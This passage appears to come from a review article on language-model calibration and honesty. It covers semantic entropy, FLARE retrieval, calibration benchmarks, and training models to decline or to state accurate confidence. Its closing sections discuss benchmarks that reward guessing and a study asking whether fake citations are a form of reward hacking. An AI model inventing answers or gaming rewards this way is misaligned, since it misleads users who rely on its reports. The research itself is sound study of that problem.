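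The team had already grouped answers by meaning, so differences in wording don't explain why the sampled confidences were so poor. Temperature scaling also helped less than in Kadavath's test. It lowered the ECE of the sampled confidences from 0.140 to 0.097 on TriviaQA and from 0.451 to 0.317 on TruthfulQA. One possible reason is that ten matching answers give a confidence of 1, which no temperature can lower.

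ChatGPT's calibration improved much more than its discrimination. To measure discrimination, the team ranked the answers by confidence and averaged the accuracy as they added answers, starting with the most confident. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT scored 0.869 with sampling and 0.894 with two guesses, while GPT-4 scored 0.950 and 0.949. Stating confidence therefore mostly corrected the scale of the numbers and did little to improve how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

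The other models benefited less consistently. With two guesses, Llama-2's ECE on TriviaQA improved from 0.151 to 0.060, but its discrimination score worsened from 0.865 to 0.815. On TruthfulQA, Claude 1's ECE was 0.432 with sampling, 0.450 with two guesses and 0.372 with four.

These results partly reverse those of Lin and colleagues, who found that answer probability worked better than stated confidence on arithmetic questions with one right answer. RLHF is a plausible reason for the difference, since it can distort the probabilities, but the two studies also used different models and tasks. Tian and colleagues discuss both 2022 papers in their review of earlier work but don't mention Jiang there.

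### Grouping answers by meaning

Like Jiang's team, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, combined different wordings of the same answer, but they did so for free-form answers, which Jiang had left out. They sampled several answers to a question and used a smaller language model to decide which ones meant the same thing. Two answers went into the same group if each implied the other in the context of the question. The researchers then added up the probabilities within each group and calculated the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the model's answers are spread over different meanings:

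$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers to question $x$ that have meaning $c$. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

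Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open base models. With the 30-billion-parameter model, it had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.79 for counting the different meanings among ten sampled answers. The model produced an average of 1.9 meanings for questions it got right and 3.9 for those it got wrong.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, applied the method to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. Averaged over six models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy, and 0.687 for a simplified version of P(IK).

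Instruction-tuned models can therefore be overconfident and still vary their answers more when they are likely to be wrong. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so distorted probabilities do little harm if the ranking stays the same. However, P(True) improved as models grew, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest it might become more competitive in very capable models.

The method finds what the researchers call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For instance, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might sometimes name the right form of a protein and sometimes a similar but wrong one. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time, semantic entropy is low and the method misses the error. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When a model gave a launch date sometimes as "1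 October 1998" and sometimes as "1998", the method treated these as different answers and reported uncertainty.

Semantic entropy resembles Jiang's pooling of paraphrases, but neither Kuhn and colleagues nor Farquhar and colleagues cite Jiang for that idea. Kuhn and colleagues cite Jiang's calibration study as earlier work on classifiers and for finding only a weak link between an answer's probability and its correctness. Farquhar and colleagues cite it as work on classifiers, which they consider a simpler setting than free-form answers.

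### Searching when probabilities are low

In 2023, Jiang returned to confidence, using it to decide when a model should look something up. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE (forward-looking active retrieval), in which the model first drafts its next sentence. If every token in the draft has a probability above a chosen threshold, the sentence stays. Otherwise, the system searches for relevant documents and the model rewrites the sentence with them in its prompt.

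The system also builds its search query from the draft. Suppose the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he actually attended the University of Delaware. Searching for the whole sentence could bring up misleading pages, so the system either removes the low-probability words or turns them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

The researchers tested FLARE on text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 model, with up to 500 examples from each of four datasets. 2WikiMultihopQA has questions that require combining facts, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, ASQA has ambiguous questions, and WikiAsp has summarization tasks. The scores are percentages of exact matches, except for WikiAsp, where the score is an automatic measure of factual consistency.

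| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA | ASQA | WikiAsp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 | 47.1 |
| One search, using the question | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 | 52.4 |
| Search for every sentence, using the previous one | 39.0 | 71.0 | 39.9 | 52.6 |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 | 53.4 |

FLARE did best on all four datasets, though its lead on ASQA and WikiAsp was small. The team found no significant gains on two others, one of short conversational replies and one of long answers to open-ended questions.

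Part of the improvement came from searching with the upcoming sentence instead of the previous one. When the system searched for every sentence, this change alone raised the score on 2WikiMultihopQA from 39.0 to 48.8. The probability threshold also affected results. On StrategyQA, accuracy dropped when the system searched for more than half of the sentences, which suggests that unnecessary searches can lower accuracy. Comparing FLARE with a system that searches equally often but at random would test more directly whether low probabilities identify the sentences that need a search.

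Jiang and colleagues justify the threshold by stating that language models tend to be well calibrated, so low probability often indicates missing knowledge. They cite three papers for this, including Kadavath's and Jiang's earlier calibration study, which is an odd choice because it found that language models were not well calibrated. But FLARE only needs low probabilities to be more common where the model lacks knowledge. It can work without good calibration because the researchers chose the threshold using separate development questions. FLARE has remained a point of comparison for later systems, including *Evolve* (2026), which retrieves material before the model starts writing.

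### Confidence after step-by-step reasoning

FLARE uses token probabilities as the model writes, but these are harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had planned to measure the calibration of token probabilities as well as stated confidence. But they found that if the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the model gives C a high probability simply because it has just written it. Jiang's measure of confidence is therefore much less informative when a model has already reasoned its way to an answer.

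Sampling complete solutions avoids this problem, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning harmed calibration on mathematics even in base models, which became underconfident. For example, if 40% of the sampled solutions reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, the most common answer is right but its confidence is only 0.4. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on harder, mostly competition-level problems.

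This fits the team's theory that a calibrated model must be able to predict its own answers in advance. To test the theory, they trained small additions to base models to predict the models' answers from the question alone. The models that learned this easily were also better calibrated.

Verbalized confidence can benefit from the reasoning that precedes it. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, became better calibrated as they reasoned. When the researchers put three examples of such reasoning in the prompts of ordinary models, these also became better calibrated on both datasets tested. Tian and colleagues had found no such benefit from step-by-step prompting in 2023, but they tested older models with a simpler prompt.

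Reasoning can also make a model overconfident. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares models' stated confidence before and after solving problems. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. GPT-5.4 was also badly calibrated on logic, with an ECE of 0.483 before solving. Calibration was better on TriviaQA and changed less between the two stages.

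### Stated confidence in 2026

Michael and colleagues tested five reasoning models and six ordinary chat models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions but underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

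The researchers created LifeEval to vary the difficulty of questions without changing their type. The model receives a person's sex and current age, and guesses their age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. As the range widened from 1 year to 20, the actual probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%, but the models' average confidence rose only from 34.2% to 80.5%.

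On LifeEval, the reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. The reasoning models' guesses were only slightly more accurate (54.2% compared with 52.8%), so most of the difference was in how well confidence matched accuracy. But the reasoning models included some of the strongest in the study, while the chat models included small and older ones, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The life tables may also have been in the models' training data.

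ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known texts, and facts that a model should have no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Their main measure was the Brier score, where lower is better. The table shows some of the results. The last column, calculated from each accuracy, gives the Brier score that a model would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

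| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
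| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The first four models did much better than they would have by always giving the same confidence, so their stated confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as they would have that way, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse. Flash-Lite was one of the newest models in the test, so calibration doesn't always improve with each release. Within each generation of Claude and Gemini, the larger model had the better Brier score. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort, but was slightly worse with high effort, at 0.121.

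The researchers also tested one volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. That is almost level with the two best models, but one person is too few to say how people in general compare.

Good calibration on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to harder work. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 when models filled gaps in proofs. Gemini 3 was the second-best model at the task, but its error was 0.27. Although GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had the same average error, at the highest level of confidence GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008 and Gemini 3.1's was 0.12, so a developer could rely much more safely on GPT-5.2's most confident answers to this task. The researchers suggest that the better-calibrated models may have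 been explicitly trained to express confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that such training could turn most of a model's confident errors into uncertain ones.

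## From 2023: training and testing models to be honest about what they know

A well-calibrated model is not necessarily honest. As Lin and colleagues had pointed out, a model could imitate a well-calibrated speaker without reporting its own beliefs. It could also have a good estimate of its chance of being right but leave it out of its answer, as base models routinely do. Suppose a base model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates an equal probability. Those probabilities are reasonable, but when the model writes a sentence, it picks one date and states it as plainly as a well-known fact.

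Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that calibrated base models must make errors of this kind, even if their training text contains none. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of them that appears exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid these errors, but it would be bad at predicting text. The proof's definition of calibration is weaker than a low ECE because it checks the model's probabilities at only one threshold.

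Calibration still matters for honesty, since a model has to be able to estimate what it knows before it can report it. The 2022 experiments with P(True) and P(IK) suggested that large models can make such estimates to some extent. Researchers then looked for ways to include them in the text that users read.

### Expressing doubt in long answers

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to state its confidence in claims throughout a paragraph. They cite Jiang's calibration study as one of several methods that work only for classification or short outputs, which is accurate because Jiang had left out free-form answers. They also list it among studies that let models express uncertainty directly, which fits less well because Jiang's team calculated confidence from probabilities rather than having the model state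 it.

The researchers sampled several paragraphs on the same subject and had a stronger model merge them into a summary that expressed confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. If nine out of ten paragraphs named the same band, for example, the summary would express about 90% confidence in that claim. They then trained Llama to write such summaries directly. Labels based on how consistently a model makes a claim are closer to a report of its internal state than the accuracy-based labels that Lin and colleagues used.

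The team then used reinforcement learning. Another model read each paragraph and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that model gave to the right answer, so a paragraph received a higher reward if it led the model towards justified confidence.

In the main test with people, readers answered trivia questions using only the paragraphs, not what they already knew. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.116, compared with 0.404 when they read paragraphs from a model trained only for factual accuracy. They were right about 60% of the time with both models. This comparison makes the training look more effective than it was, because the other model didn't state how confident it was. With that model, readers' ECE almost exactly equaled their error rate, as it would if they were always certain.

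In tests with simulated readers, Llama had an ECE of 0.257 on the trivia questions when its prompt contained eight examples of paragraphs with stated confidence, and 0.108 after the full training. On biomedical questions, which were unlike the training questions, its ECE was 0.476 with the examples and 0.342 after the training, which still helped but left the model badly calibrated.

### Training models to decline

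A model can also learn to decline to answer, rather than state its confidence and leave the decision to the reader. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added a token meaning "I don't know" to a model's vocabulary. They cite Jiang's calibration study as an example of a common approach, transforming the raw scores used to compute a model's probabilities.

They continued training on ordinary text, without labelled questions. Normally, the training target puts all the probability on the token that actually comes next. Whenever the model ranked another token higher, the researchers moved a share $\lambda$ of the target to the new token:

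$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{P(\text{right token})}{P(\text{top token})}\right)$$

If the right token has a probability of 0.1 and the model's top choice has 0.4, $\lambda$ is 0.375. The target puts 62.5% on the right token and 37.5% on the new "I don't know" token. If the model's top choice is right, $\lambda$ is zero, and the training penalizes any probability on the "I don't know" token.

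The table shows results for Mistral 7B on trivia and on PopQA, a set of database facts phrased as questions. Precision is the percentage of attempted questions that the model answered correctly, and recall is the percentage of all questions that it answered correctly.

| Method | TriviaQA, precision | TriviaQA, recall | PopQA, precision | PopQA, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, always answers | 52.0 | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
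| Declines if the first token's probability is low | 70.4 | 41.1 | 64.6 | 20.6 |
| Declines if sampled answers disagree | 68.5 | 52.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| "I don't know" token | 72.5 | 52.0 | 78.1 | 20.5 |

On TriviaQA, the trained model declined about 28% of the questions without lowering the share it answered correctly. On PopQA, it declined about three quarters of the questions and lost more than two fifths of its correct answers. A threshold on token probability, the method closest to Jiang's use of probability as confidence, was almost as precise on TriviaQA but lost many more correct answers. The new token did not work in the two smallest models tested, whose training became unstable.

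Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for declining to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and "I don't know" earns 0.3. The model then scores higher on average by declining whenever its chance of being right is below 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models, and that changing the size of the reward gave direct control over the trade-off. *I-CALM* (2026) also uses incentives to decline, but leaves the model unchanged.

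### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward for declining teaches a model where to stop answering, but not to distinguish a 40% chance of being right from a 90% chance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rewarded models for stating that chance accurately. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

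where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for one answer. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only $(q-p)^2$ depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when $q = p$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.24. Stating 1.0 gives an average penalty of 0.40, because the penalty is 1 in the 40% of cases where the answer is wrong.

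The reward for a right answer is also necessary. With only the penalty, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state a confidence of zero and avoid any penalty, which would make it perfectly calibrated but unhelpful. With both parts, a model that states its true chance $p$ of being right scores $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

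Some other penalties that favour truthful confidence lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 20% chance of being right would earn about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues proved that the combination works for the Brier score and for similar penalties with a limited range.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to vary how much the model could know. "Ordinary reinforcement learning" in the table rewards only right answers. The last two columns average the results over six other sets of questions, on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

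| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, AUROC | HotpotQA, ECE | Other sets, AUROC | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, separate model trained to predict correctness | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
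| Calibration reward, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. The calibration reward cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and left accuracy almost unchanged. The improvement in Brier score was less impressive, since the trained model scored 0.21 and would have scored about 0.235 by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

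The average probability of the answer's tokens resembles Jiang's measure, although Damani and colleagues do not cite him. It had the best AUROC on HotpotQA but was badly overconfident, the same problem that Michael and colleagues had found after step-by-step reasoning. The main comparison did not include temperature scaling, Jiang's remedy for overconfidence, so it doesn't show how much scaling could have reduced the problem.

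The reward mattered more than the instruction to reason about uncertainty. Giving that instruction to the model trained only for right answers lowered its ECE slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. When the researchers told the model trained with the calibration reward to skip this reasoning, its ECE rose to only 0.09.

The results were weaker in mathematics. After training on mathematics problems, the model trained with the calibration reward and the separate predictor both had an ECE of 0.10, but the predictor had a higher AUROC, at 0.78 compared with 0.67. On unfamiliar questions, the HotpotQA-trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. Its average ECE on those questions was 0.21, which is too high for a user to treat its stated confidence as the probability that an answer is correct.

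Like the training by Lin and colleagues, this method does not directly check whether a model reports its internal state. But any internal signal that improves the prediction also raises the reward, so the training should favour using it. The method also needs questions with known answers.

### Knowledge that models do not express

To test whether a model reports what it knows, researchers need to measure its knowledge separately from its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge of a fact as the ability to score right answers above wrong ones. For example, two wordings of the right answer and three wrong answers make six right-wrong pairs. If a scoring method ranks the right answer higher in five of them, the model's measured knowledge of that fact is 5/6, or about 0.83.

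The researchers compared three scores calculated from a model's output probabilities with the score of a linear classifier, which they trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer was right. The three output scores were the answer's probability, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). If the classifier ranks answers better than every output score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

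They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or whom a person married. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. The classifier measured more knowledge than any output score did in all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

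For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. Using the classifier to choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy over the model's usual answer by 12% in relative terms. Accuracy could have improved by a further 40% if the model had produced the correct answers that the classifier would have ranked first.

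The definition resembles Jiang's argument about prompts, because it averages over all the ways of asking a question. But in the experiment, Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question to save computation. A better prompt might therefore elicit some of the knowledge they call hidden.

Probing with a classifier has the opposite risk, because the classifier may learn something that the model does not know. Zhong and colleagues had raised this objection to prompts fitted to known facts. Gekhman and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing relations whose answers are hard to guess and by keeping the tested facts out of the classifier's training. A successful classifier still shows only that the model's activity contains information about correctness, and the model may not be able to use that information when it writes.

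Training a classifier requires labelled answers and access to a model's internal activity, whereas prompting requires only the ability to send the model text. A classifier is also not always more informative. The linear classifier that Damani and colleagues trained on their model's internal activity had an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.72 for token probabilities. Their model had reasoned through long passages before answering, whereas Gekhman's models recalled single facts.

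A model that fails to express knowledge is not necessarily dishonest. In Gekhman's most extreme cases, the model had 1,000 chances to give the right answer and never did, which looks more like a failure of recall than concealment. To call the model dishonest, we would need evidence that it could have given the answer, or admitted its doubt, but didn't.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage models from admitting doubt. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, while declining to answer always scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank an admission of ignorance below a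 fair answer containing a falsehood.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore pick the less reliable model.

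Benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers use them to choose versions and methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning applies the same incentive directly if it rewards only right answers. The collapse of stated confidence in Damani's experiment supports this part of the argument, although that training did not reward confidence statements, whether good or bad.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a reply to a paper by Kalai and colleagues, rejects the idea that models guess because of incentives. It argues that a language model can only generate text, so what looks like a choice to guess rather than withhold an answer is the only thing the model can do. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of that paper, disagrees, saying that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can decline to answer when uncertain.

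The training results support OpenAI's position on this point. "I don't know" is also text, and Cohen's model learned to produce it mostly in place of wrong answers on TriviaQA. The model's activity only has to differ in a way that training can link to declining, so no conscious choice is needed. The reply is more convincing as a warning that incentives cannot supply missing information, since better scoring can teach a model to decline a question about an unknown birthday without teaching it the date.

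### Separating honesty from accuracy

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question, a format that they call an open rubric. For example, the instructions might say that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and "I don't know" earns zero. A model with a chance $p$ of being right then earns an average of

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

by answering, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than 0.75. In general, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$. By changing the penalty, researchers can check whether a model declines more often when errors cost more. The model does not have to state a number, and the test does not depend on how it words its answer.

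The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered SimpleQA questions twice and declined to answer when it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so the method looked harmful when judged by accuracy alone. Open rubrics made the method more attractive, and GPT-5-mini scored higher than o4-mini under them.

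An open rubric tests whether a model acts on an estimate of its own knowledge. It cannot detect the dishonesty of a model that deliberately withholds a fact, because that model would look the same as one that did not know it. It also doesn't show why a model invents an answer when it could have declined.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) addresses that second problem. Kalai and colleagues attribute invented answers to both missing knowledge and bad incentives, but do not separate the two experimentally. The new study compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is nearly equally able to answer both kinds, but the honest response differs, so ability alone should not explain a difference in behaviour. The researchers also examine the model's internal state and the effects of prompt changes and training after the base-model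 stage. Accuracy alone could not distinguish an invented citation from a sincere mistake, because it counts both as the same error.
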